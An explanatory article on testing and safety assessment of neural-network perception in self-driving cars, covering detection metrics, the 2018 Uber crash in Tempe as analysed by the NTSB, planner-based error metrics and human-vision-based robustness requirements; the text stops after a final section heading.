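# Quality assurance for deep-learning perception in self-driving cars: testing, defect analysis and safety assessment

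## How a self-driving car perceives the road, and why ordinary software testing does not fit

A self-driving car uses an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task. Its perception system turns data from cameras, lidar and radar into a description of the surroundings, including where other vehicles are, how fast they are moving and whether someone is standing at the kerb. Engineers build most of the perception system from deep neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples that people have labelled. Quality assurance for these networks means testing them, analysing their defects and arguing that a car that depends on them is safe enough for public roads.

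By August 2026, the robotaxis of Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had covered more than 200 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Many more cars have systems that drive under a person's supervision. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) summarises the levels, from 0 to 5, that the engineering body SAE International uses to classify all these systems. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver is still responsible for safety. At Level 4, the system does all the driving and handles its own failures, but only within its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is designed for. For example, a taxi service's ODD could be limited to the mapped streets of one city, speeds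 under 70 km/h and weather without snow.

### From sensor data to steering

The classical design is modular. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes it as a chain of sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control, with each module passing its result to the next.

A self-driving car first senses its surroundings, using several sensors that supply different information. Lidar measures distance with laser light and gives the three-dimensional shape of the scene as a cloud of points. Only cameras capture colour and text, which the car needs to read signs and tell a red light from a green one. Radar measures speed directly and keeps working in heavy rain, fog and dust. Satellite positioning and motion sensors locate the car, and many systems refine this estimate by matching lidar points against a detailed map.

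The next steps are easiest to follow in a system whose design is public, such as Autoware, an open-source modular ADS that began at Nagoya University in 2015. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* documents the current version module by module. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead.

A neural network detects and classifies objects at the same time, using the lidar points from a square that reaches 76.8 metres from the car in each direction. For each object it finds, it outputs a three-dimensional box, a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score. By default, the software discards boxes that score below 0.35. A much simpler routine, which involves no training, runs alongside the network. It removes the points belonging to the ground and groups the rest into clusters. This routine cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a post, but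 it can detect that something solid is there, which helps when the network fails to recognise an object.

Sensor fusion combines evidence from different sensors, either early or late in processing. Early fusion feeds camera images and lidar points into one network. This can improve detection, but it makes the main detector depend on working cameras. If a camera stops sending, one of Autoware's fusion networks keeps using the last image it received, however old. Autoware's developers therefore advise against such networks where camera data often drop out. Late fusion runs each detector separately and then merges their bounding boxes.

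In Autoware, the tracker merges up to twelve streams of detections. It estimates the current position of each object it is already tracking, matches new detections to those estimates and corrects them. It also deletes stale tracks and starts new ones. This gives the pedestrian a persistent identity and a velocity. Settings control how much the tracker relies on each stream. For example, a cluster of lidar points can start a new track, but the tracker does not use the cluster's size estimate. The tracker publishes its list of objects ten times a second and uses the estimated position when a detection is missing, so a pedestrian whom the detector misses for a single frame stays in the car's description of the road.

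Prediction then extends each track a few seconds into the future. Autoware does this mostly by following the lanes on the map. Autoware's developers treat prediction as part of perception, while Tang and colleagues treat it as part of planning. The planning module chooses a route, decides on actions such as yielding or changing lane, and computes a path and speed. Control converts the path and speed into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes.

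The modular design makes faults easier to find, since an engineer can check the output of each stage to see where a pedestrian was lost. But errors in one module also carry over to the next. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026), a review of both designs, gives the example of a misread traffic light, which leads to a wrong plan even if the planner works perfectly. The limited interfaces between modules also lose information. If the detector passes on only a box and a class label, the planner can't account for the fact that the person in the box is looking down at a phone.

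### End-to-end driving networks

An end-to-end network has none of these connections. It turns raw sensor data into steering and acceleration, and engineers train it as a single piece. In 1989, ALVINN, a network with one hidden layer of 29 units, already steered a vehicle from a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and laser range readings. In the 2020s, developers began training such networks on a much larger scale, using driving data from whole fleets. The networks first learn to imitate good human drivers and then learn, by trial and reward, to handle rare situations better than imitation alone would allow. Nebot and Berrio Perez date Tesla's switch to an end-to-end network to 2024, when version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with one network.

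Tesla made debugging harder by giving up the modular approach. In a talk quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the company's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that approach was "so much easier to debug", but that writing human values into code had proved very difficult. Waymo uses a design in between. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), engineers can train the whole model jointly, but the model still produces explicit objects and road features that other software can check, and a separate layer vets every proposed path before the car follows it. Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar. Axios also pointed out that the standards Waymo favours suit a company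 with its head start, so the statement is evidence of one developer's experience rather than a neutral verdict.

The difference matters a great deal for testing, because a purely end-to-end network produces no list of detected pedestrians to compare with the truth, only a steering command that may be right for the wrong reason. Research has been slow to follow the industry toward end-to-end designs. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) counts 29 studies of modular designs and 8 of end-to-end ones among those that compare complete driving systems in simulation and in reality. Most of what researchers know about testing perception therefore concerns systems in which perception has a separate output.

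### What software testing takes for granted

Suppose a conventional program must sound a warning when a car exceeds the speed limit by more than 5 km/h. That requirement is the program's specification, and it defines the correct behaviour for every possible input. A tester derives test cases from it. With a limit of 50 km/h, for example, the program should stay silent at 55 and sound the warning at 56. The specification also serves as the test oracle, which is whatever determines whether a test's output is right or wrong. To judge whether the tests are sufficient, the tester uses a coverage criterion, a measure of how much of the program they have exercised, such as the share of its lines that have run. If the warning sounds at 55, a programmer finds the comparison that uses "at least" instead of "more than" and corrects it. Rerunning the old tests then helps catch regressions, which are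 behaviours that worked in one version and fail in a later one.

Ordinary testing works well for code like this, and a driving system contains a lot of it, such as Autoware's tracker with its queues and timers. But the trained detector that feeds the tracker violates nearly every assumption in the previous paragraph.

A perception network has no specification in the sense that ordinary software does, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels or laser points. People label the pedestrians they recognise, and the network's behaviour comes from those labels. The closest thing to a definition is the list of classes and the annotators' instructions, which contain choices that a reader would not guess from the word "pedestrian". The widely used driving dataset nuScenes has labels for 23 classes of object. The supplement to *nuScenes* (2020) records that, for the detection benchmark,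 the researchers merged adults, children, construction workers and police officers into "pedestrian" and removed classes with fewer than 10,000 annotations. The benchmark leaves out wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices, so a detector can rank first on it without having been scored on any wheelchairs. Autoware's detectors can output twelve classes, including "pedestrian" but not "wheelchair user". Whether they classify a person in a wheelchair as a pedestrian, as "unknown" or not at all depends on the training examples.

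Without a specification, building the test oracle takes a lot of work, because a person has to mark the right answer for each test image, and people disagree about cases such as a half-hidden figure at dusk. Engineers also can't require every answer to be right. Autoware's *Perception component design* lists "error-free recognition" among its non-goals and leaves it to those who build on the platform. A single failed test reveals a bug in a speed warning, but every detector misses some pedestrians, so someone must decide which misses, and how many, are unacceptable.

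Of the ordinary testing methods, code coverage suits neural networks worst. A network's code is a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, with no "if pedestrian" branch. Processing a single photograph of an empty road runs practically every line, so full coverage shows that the arithmetic executes but not whether the network can find a cyclist in the rain. Researchers have proposed counting active neurons instead of lines, a measure known as neuron coverage. Car makers met this problem early because ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, called for both code inspection and structural coverage. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research and held workshops with automotive experts in Sweden. They concluded that neither practice carries over to a network, whose behaviour may be encoded in hundreds of millions of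 weights that no reviewer can interpret.

Repair is harder for the same reason, since no single weight corresponds to a faulty line of code. The usual remedy for a missed pedestrian is to collect more similar examples and retrain, which can alter the response to any input, even one unrelated to the fault. A retrained detector that misses 80 of 10,000 pedestrians looks better than an old version that missed 100 of the same 10,000. But if only 30 of those 80 were also missed before, the new version misses 50 people whom the old one found. A programmer who edits one function can often show that the rest of the program is unaffected, and so limit how much to retest, but after retraining no part of the detector's behaviour can be assumed unchanged. Companies still retrain constantly. Waymo describes a continuous cycle in which software flags poor driving in the company's logs, engineers retrain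 the models on what it finds, and the results are checked in simulation before release.

### Scoring a detector, and what the score hides

With no specification to check against, engineers compare a detector's output with human labels and report statistics. Two are basic. Precision is the share of the detector's reports that correspond to a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds:

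precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

If a test set contains 100 pedestrians and the detector reports 90, of which 81 are real, its precision is 90% and its recall 81%. Lowering the minimum confidence score at which the software keeps a box tends to raise recall but reduce precision. The detector finds some of the pedestrians it had missed, but it also makes more false detections, for which the car may brake without cause.

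To count a detector's errors, an engineer must first decide when a predicted box matches a labelled one. The common measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a pedestrian's labelled box and the predicted box are both 10 by 10, and one is shifted sideways by 5, they share an area of 5 × 10 = 50 and together cover 100 + 100 − 50 = 150. Their IoU is 50/150, or about 0.33. This is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the labelled pedestrian counts as a false negative and the predicted box as a false positive. The boxes would match only if the shift were no more than about 3.3. Yet the detector did respond to the person, and a car that braked for the misplaced box might well have stopped in time.

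Average precision (AP) removes the dependence on one confidence setting. The evaluator lowers the setting step by step, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve, so a perfect detector scores 1, or 100%. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean AP over all classes. AP still depends considerably on the matching rule. The nuScenes benchmark matches boxes by distance instead of IoU, and for the same output from one early lidar detector, PointPillars, the AP for pedestrians was 49.9% when a match had to lie within half a metre and 66.8% when it had to lie within four metres.

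Averaging over classes can hide still more. On the same benchmark, PointPillars and MonoDIS, a detector that uses a single camera, had almost the same mAP, 30.5% and 30.4%, which newer detectors far exceed. On bicycles, however, PointPillars scored 1.1% and MonoDIS 24.5%, while on cars PointPillars led by 68.4% to 47.8%. The bicycle score also depended on which bicycles were counted. When the researchers counted only those on roads and pavements, leaving out those that were probably parked and half hidden, the AP of PointPillars rose from 1% to 30%. At night, the mAP of PointPillars fell by 36% relative to its overall value, and that of two camera-based detectors fell by more than half, so a score pooled over day and night is a poor guide to performance in an ODD that includes darkness.

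The most serious omission occurs within a single class. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, 100 of whom use wheelchairs, and a detector finds all the others but none of the wheelchair users. It would pass an acceptance test that requires 99% recall on pedestrians, even though its recall for wheelchair users is zero. The tracker cannot correct this, because it can fill in an occasional missed frame but cannot maintain a track that the detector never started.

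Splitting the score by group would expose the problem if the test data included group labels, but most do not. *PMMA* (2026), which presents a dataset of people using wheelchairs, walkers and canes, notes that few public datasets distinguish these pedestrians, although they are more vulnerable than other road users. Small groups also make the miss rate hard to estimate. A detector that found all 100 wheelchair users in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 3%, because a detector with that rate would find all 100 about one time in twenty.

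Some newer measures are designed to reflect what the rest of the car needs from perception. In *nuScenes Revisited*, Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) explain that the benchmark's main score combines mAP with errors in position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes, and that it corresponds more closely to the quality of the resulting driving plans than mAP does. This score separates the two detectors above, with 45.3% for PointPillars and 38.4% for MonoDIS, largely because the camera-based MonoDIS estimated speeds badly. For trackers, the benchmark also reports the longest time for which the system loses an object. The best entry in the 2019 tracking challenge scored 1.38 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 19 metres.

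### Testing without labels, and testing the whole car

Labels are costly, but a tester can sometimes do without them by using a metamorphic relation, which is a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. For example, if a tester mirrors a street photograph from left to right, every pedestrian box should move to the mirrored position. If the detector finds three people in the original and two in the mirror image, the tester knows that at least one result is wrong, even though nobody has marked where the pedestrians are.

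The method cannot catch a detector that overlooks the same person in both pictures, because the relation still holds. The relation must also suit the detector being tested. Mirroring reverses the lettering on road signs and puts traffic on the other side of the road, so it suits a pedestrian detector better than a sign reader. A failure on a strange enough picture may also have little bearing on real streets.

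All of these scores and checks belong to model-level testing, which examines a network alone on recorded or generated inputs, for example by running a pedestrian detector over 5,000 stored street images and comparing its boxes with the labels. System-level testing runs the whole driving system while its actions change what it sees next. For example, a virtual pedestrian steps out in a simulator, and the tester checks whether the car stops. Waymo's engineers stress this feedback between the car's actions and what it sees. In a plain replay of recorded traffic, the other vehicles move as they did on the day, whatever the car does, so the tester cannot see what would have happened after a swerve or a hard stop.

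The test oracle is simpler at system level, because a collision is a failure by any definition. But the cause of a failure is harder to trace, and a simulated street never exactly matches a real one, a difference known as the reality gap.

The importance of a mistake can also differ between the two levels. Suppose a detector picks up a crossing pedestrian half a second late. At ten frames a second, it misses five boxes, which barely changes recall on a test set of thousands. But at 50 km/h the car travels seven metres in that time, which may determine whether it stops before reaching the person. Missing five boxes on someone walking away along the far pavement lowers recall by the same amount but doesn't change the car's path.

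## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: a pedestrian detected but not understood

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own ADS, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The ADS had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 107 metres away. The fullest account of those 5.6 seconds is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame.

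### The last six seconds

Uber's software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". The class usually determined a goal. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would generally have the goal of following that lane. The software predicted where an object would go from its goal and its tracking history, meaning its earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software dropped the history and treated the object as new. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, so the software assumed they would stay where they were.

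The woman was crossing from the car's left, at a right angle to the traffic. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) in the right-hand lane. The NTSB reconstructed the following sequence from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Tracking history | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | First detection | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | None | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None after change of class | Static |
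| 3.9 | Vehicle | Available | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | None after each change | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None after change of class | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Available | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | None after change of class | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | None after change of class | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

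At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman to the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software began a one-second delay in which it held back emergency braking. At 0.2 seconds it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 63 km/h. The car had slowed by then, mostly for a right turn planned at the next junction.

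### Where the design failed

Uber's software was not required to expect pedestrians to cross outside marked crossings. It could recognise a pedestrian in the middle of a block, but it did not assign that person the goal of reaching the other side. It might still have predicted the victim's crossing from her measured velocity if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never did. The NTSB's account is not entirely consistent, as one passage attributes the misclassifications to the lack of a crosswalk, while its later analysis treats classification and goals as separate limitations. Uber had reason to foresee the situation. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training included practice with them.

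A different fault lay in the interface between classification and prediction. Software can detect a person's sideways movement only by comparing positions over time, but this software discarded the earlier positions whenever it changed the object's class. When a class persisted for a moment, the goal assigned to the object was misleading, because the software assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow the lane. The software thus had more than four seconds of measurements of someone crossing the road but never used them as a single track.

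Uber's software delayed braking for most of the time that was left. It declared an emergency if avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 m/s², about 0.7 g, or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the car would brake to those limits only if that could still prevent the crash, not to soften the impact. Even without the delay, the car could not have reached 7 m/s², because building up to it at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds and only 1.2 seconds remained. The recorded speeds suggest that immediate braking within the limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 63 to about 56 km/h.

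Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever the ADS was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between the systems' commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. In 17 of them, its automatic braking slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, supports its results. Thatcham replicated the crash conditions on a closed course with a motorised dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

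This left the operator as the main protection in an emergency, yet the software didn't alert her when the one-second delay began. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. It also cited research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

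### Safety management after the crash

The NTSB found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors, and traced all three to a poor safety culture. At the time, Uber's self-driving group had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The NTSB recommended that Uber complete a safety management system that included a safety policy, a process for managing risks, continual checks that the controls work, and training and communication across the company. It asked the federal road-safety regulator to require safety self-assessments from developers and evaluate them. It also asked Arizona to have experts review each developer's plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators before issuing a testing permit.

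After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its class changed and to allow it to assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road at any point. Uber also removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard even when this could only make a crash less severe, and raised the limit on changes in deceleration to 20 m/s³. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Uber resumed tests on public roads in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 40 km/h, with two people in each car and a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. The company set up a separate safety department and expected the full safety management system to take four to five years.

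According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. That version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before it. It also contained other changes, so the replay cannot show which repair mattered most. Success on a crash that everybody had already studied is also weak evidence that the software would handle the next unusual pedestrian. Uber reported that removing the delay did not increase false emergency braking, but only at 40 km/h, well below the car's speed in Tempe.

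### What a detection score would have hidden

A metric that ignores class would have counted the woman as detected, since the system tracked her until the crash. A pedestrian-only metric would have registered the wrong labels, but only as a few dozen missed boxes in a large test set. Pedestrian recall can also be high while the software keeps losing a person's movement history. If a detector runs ten times a second and mislabels a pedestrian in every tenth frame, its recall for that person is 90%, but software that discards the history at each change of class never has a full second of movement to work with.

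A high detection score would not have revealed the missing requirement to handle jaywalkers, because even if a perfect detector had labelled the victim "pedestrian" in every frame, the software would still not have assigned her the goal of crossing. Nor would it have revealed the braking delay or the dependence on the operator, since both come into play after detection. A system-level test with a simulated jaywalker could have exposed the delay. Addressing the operator's inattention required the kind of risk assessment that Uber lacked.

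### Weighing errors by their effect on driving

Some researchers have tried to bring detection scores closer to driving by asking how much each perception error changes the car's plan. The best-known measure is Planning KL-Divergence (PKL), which Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, defined with the help of a neural planner. They trained the planner on about 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes. Given a map and a set of objects, it outputs a probability for each 30-centimetre square in which the car might be at each moment over the next four seconds. The evaluator runs it twice, once with the human-labelled objects and once with the detector's output, and compares the two results:

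PKL = sum over future moments of D(P ‖ Q), where D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

P(x) is the probability of position x given the true objects, and Q(x) is its probability given the detected ones. Suppose that, for one future moment, the planner assigns 90% to a position before a crossing and 10% to a position beyond it, given the true objects. If the detector misses a pedestrian at the crossing and the two probabilities swap, the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln (1/9), or about 1.76. The divergence is zero if the detector misses only a distant parked car and the probabilities don't change. A perfect detector never changes the probabilities, so its PKL is zero.

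When Philion and colleagues deleted vehicles from the labelled scenes, PKL got worse if the vehicles were close or fast, while the main nuScenes score hardly changed. They also asked online workers which of two sets of errors was more dangerous, using scenes where the two measures gave different results. The workers' 730 judgements matched PKL 79% of the time, although comments suggested that some workers had not fully understood the task.

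PKL also changes the ranking of real detectors. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020), co-written by two of PKL's inventors, applied it to every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. Its rank correlation with mAP was 0.93 over all entries but only 0.47 among those with an mAP above 0.45. At night, one lidar detector's mAP fell from 0.53 to 0.37, yet its PKL improved from 0.77 to 0.30, possibly because emptier streets make planning easier. The researchers reported median PKL to limit the influence of outliers. This is a serious drawback for safety, because a single person on an otherwise empty road at night, as in Tempe, is such an outlier.

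A changed plan is also an imperfect guide to harm. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, point out that a phantom traffic cone may cause a long but harmless detour, while an error that shifts the path only slightly may make the car hit a real cone. They instead measure how an error changes the planner's comparison of its options. In their example, hitting a cone carries a penalty of 10 points and a hard stop a penalty of 5. If the cone is really off to the side, driving on is better by 5 points. If perception places it in front of the car, stopping appears better by 5. The method needs a planner that assigns explicit values to its options, so it does not suit a network that simply imitates human driving.

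### Does the result depend on the planner?

PKL measures the effect of errors on one planner, and a car with a different planner might react differently. Philion and colleagues reply that theirs is only one possible planner and that they do not want PKL to be the sole measure of a detector. This is reasonable, but it leaves open whether a ranking of detectors made with one planner holds for another.

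It is also uncertain whether such metrics predict driving better than ordinary scores do. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) ran 16 detectors in the same driving system in the CARLA simulator. The number of collisions had a correlation of 0.91 with the nuScenes score, 0.90 with average precision, and only 0.77 with the average distance between the paths planned from true and from detected objects. They did not test PKL itself, and they too used a single planner, so their result is open to the same objection.

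Two papers from 2026 indicate roughly how much the choice of planner matters. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* ranks driving situations by how much detection quality affects each of two planners' plans. Where both planners were affected, the rankings had correlations of 0.62 to 0.81. *Check Your Blind Spots* describes a method that places hypothetical objects around the car, notes where they would change the plan, and concentrates perception on those areas. When the researchers used areas calculated for a much simpler braking controller, the planner's choices matched the reference in 96.5% of scenes, 1.3 percentage points less than with its own areas. Perception thus seems to matter in broadly the same situations and areas for different planners, but the match does not seem close enough for one planner to replace another in a safety argument.

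It is also possible to leave the planner out. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, convert each missed object into the hardest braking it would have demanded. For an object that is not moving along the road, the required deceleration is

a = v² / (2 (R − v t))

where v is the car's speed, R the distance and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. With the Tempe figures, the formula gives about 1.9 m/s² at the first detection, which is comfortable braking, and about 3 m/s² at 3.9 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds it gives more than 11 m/s², beyond the 9 m/s² or so that police measured for that car on that road.

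On two public datasets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds Kaul and colleagues set for critical errors. But their calculation does not account for lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical on nuScenes were not in the self-driving car's path. They recommend using the calculation to find cases worth examining, not to certify safety.

PKL in its original form would probably have missed the central fault in Tempe. Its planner receives three map layers and one layer of boxes for each of five moments, and nothing in these layers distinguishes a pedestrian from a bicycle, so a constantly changing label on a correctly placed box would barely affect the score. To find the fault, Uber would have had to feed the changing labels into its own prediction and planning software. A company testing its own car needs the metric to depend on the planner that will drive it,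 although dependence on one planner is a weakness in a public ranking of detectors.

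## Writing requirements for perception by measuring what humans can see

Uber could have stated in ordinary words that pedestrians may cross a road anywhere, but a requirement for the network that has to find them is harder to write. To test "detect pedestrians in fog", engineers must first decide how thick the fog may be and how many pedestrians the network may miss. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, answered the first question by experiment. They measured how far a photograph can deteriorate before people stop recognising what is in it, and required a network to do as well within that range as on the original photographs.

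### From a damaged photograph to a requirement

The method starts with a transformation, a program that alters a photograph to mimic a hazard on the road, such as blur from a badly focused lens. To choose transformations, Hu and colleagues used CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 things that can go wrong between the light source and the vision software. They kept the 954 entries they could represent by changing a single image and matched them to transformations in public software. Their experiments used eight: defocus blur, frost, brightness, contrast, colour jitter, changes to the red, green and blue values, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise (random speckle).

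The strength setting of a transformation is a poor guide to its effect. Brightening a dark photograph may reveal a car, while the same setting may wash out a car in a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore measured the visible change, Δv, with an existing score called Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original's visual information survives:

Δv = 1 − VIF(original, altered)

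Δv is 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the picture, and 1 if no visual information is left. One altered photograph of a car had a Δv of 0.985. People could still recognise the car, but ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, could not.

For the human trial, the next step, Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people online. Participants saw each photograph for a fifth of a second, a limit meant to make the comparison with a network fair, and chose between "car" and "not car". For each transformation, the researchers took 1,000 pairs of original and altered images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and showed every image to five people. No one saw two versions of the same photograph. This produced 40,000 answers on altered images and 40,000 on originals.

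Hu and colleagues then sorted the pairs by Δv and looked for the threshold tc, the point at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. A second threshold, tp, marks where people begin to change their answers. For defocus blur, tc was 0.98, so people could recognise cars in almost any blurred photograph. It was 0.84 for frost and 0.48 for colour jitter.

Each threshold completes one class of requirement. Correctness-preservation demands that the network be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals:

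m(altered images with Δv ≤ tc) ≥ m(original images)

Here m is accuracy for a classifier, and it could be average precision for a detector. Prediction-preservation demands that the network keep giving the same answer:

s(pairs with Δv ≤ tp) ≥ s(pairs with Δv ≤ ε)

Here s is the share of pairs in which the original and the altered image get the same answer. Only the 5% least altered pairs fall below ε. These pairs serve as the baseline because comparing an image with itself would always give 100%. Engineers can check the second requirement on unlabeled images.

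### A worked example with blur

To test ResNet50 on defocus blur, the software blurs photographs by random amounts and keeps those with a Δv of up to 0.98. ResNet50 classified 99.61% of the originals correctly and 99.21% of the blurred versions. In 10,000 photographs, that is an increase from 39 errors to 79. The network passes only if

(accuracy on originals − accuracy on altered images) + 1.645σ ≤ 0

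where σ is the statistical uncertainty of the difference and the factor 1.645 gives 95% confidence. The difference is 0.0040. Since this is already above zero, ResNet50 fails whatever the value of σ.

None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met either requirement with 95% confidence. They attribute this to training data that did not cover the range that people tolerate. But the test is also very strict. For ResNet50 with Gaussian noise, they drew 200 batches of 50 images and found a difference of 0.0045 with a σ of 0.0061. With that σ, a network that lost no accuracy would still fail, because 1.645 × 0.0061 is about 0.010. To pass, it would have to be about one percentage point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, and ResNet50, at 99.53% on clean images, could gain less than half a point. More test images would reduce σ, but a network equally accurate on both sets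 would still usually fail. To be usable, the requirement would have to state a small drop in accuracy that engineers are willing to accept.

Some failures are therefore more serious than others. With Gaussian noise, the six ImageNet networks lost between 0.11 and 0.45 percentage points, less than the uncertainty reported for ResNet50, so their ranking may be due to chance. The losses were much larger on CIFAR-10, a set of low-resolution pictures for which Hu and colleagues ran a separate human trial. One network fell from 99.4% to 91.3% there when the contrast changed.

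The method also exposed a gap in ImageNet-C, the usual benchmark for damaged images. The benchmark applies each transformation at five fixed strengths, and for noise, blur and frost, these strengths cover only part of the range that people tolerate.

### Is human vision the right standard?

Both requirements compare a network's performance on altered images with its own performance on the originals. In one of Hu and colleagues' illustrations, ResNet50 correctly classifies one of three original photographs and two of six brightened versions. Its accuracy is one third both times, so it meets the correctness requirement. A detector could likewise pass if it missed every wheelchair user in both clear weather and fog. The human trial determines the conditions under which performance must hold, but someone still has to decide how good that performance must be.

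The requirement also averages over the whole range of damage. If a tenth of the test images are heavily blurred and the network's accuracy on them falls by four points, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, as ResNet50's did. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, avoided this by plotting accuracy at every level of visible change, for people and for networks. Their trial was much larger, with 7,718 participants, 14 transformations, 21 networks and 16 categories of object. They scored each network by how much of the human curve it reached:

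index = 1 − (area by which people lead the network) / (area under people's curve)

An index of 1 means that the network is at least as good as people at every level. No network reached 1 for accuracy, and the gap was widest for blur. But under heavy Gaussian noise (Δv above 0.85), the three best networks were more accurate than people. A requirement that ends where human performance drops sets no standard for networks beyond that point, even though a car could use the extra ability.

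People and networks also fail in different ways. Shen and colleagues found that four kinds of noise had almost the same effect on people, but networks coped better with heavy uniform noise than with heavy Gaussian noise. A tester can therefore reuse the human threshold for one of these kinds of noise on the others, but must still test the network on each.

The method is also limited because participants looked at photographs rather than streets. If glare washes out the camera image, people cannot find a pedestrian in it either, so the requirement does not apply, even though a driver at the scene might have seen the pedestrian. The method applies even less to lidar. VIF compares images, and Shen and colleagues restrict their measure to changes in pixel values, which excludes changes in geometry. People also have no everyday skill at finding pedestrians in a point cloud. Lidar also works in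 darkness, where people see poorly, so matching human sight there would be a modest goal.

Hu and colleagues anticipate a different objection, that human performance is too demanding a target. They answer that a fair comparison requires it and that networks might reach it after training on images from the whole tolerated range. Shen and colleagues later tried such training on a small scale, with about 12,000 images. For a standard ResNet50 and frosted-glass distortion, average accuracy over the whole range rose from 47% to 65% and the index from 0.57 to 0.77. This only partly supports the reply, because the network improved considerably but remained well short of human performance.

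A company could not adopt the published thresholds directly. They come from a choice between "car" and "not car", which doesn't cover pedestrians or where objects are. They also depend on the images: the threshold for frost was 0.84 on ImageNet and 0.61 on CIFAR-10. But repeating the trial for a new camera would take little time. Hu and colleagues put the viewing time at about 1,000 seconds per transformation, compared with about 600,000 seconds to label a typical training set.

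### Starting from the drive or the camera

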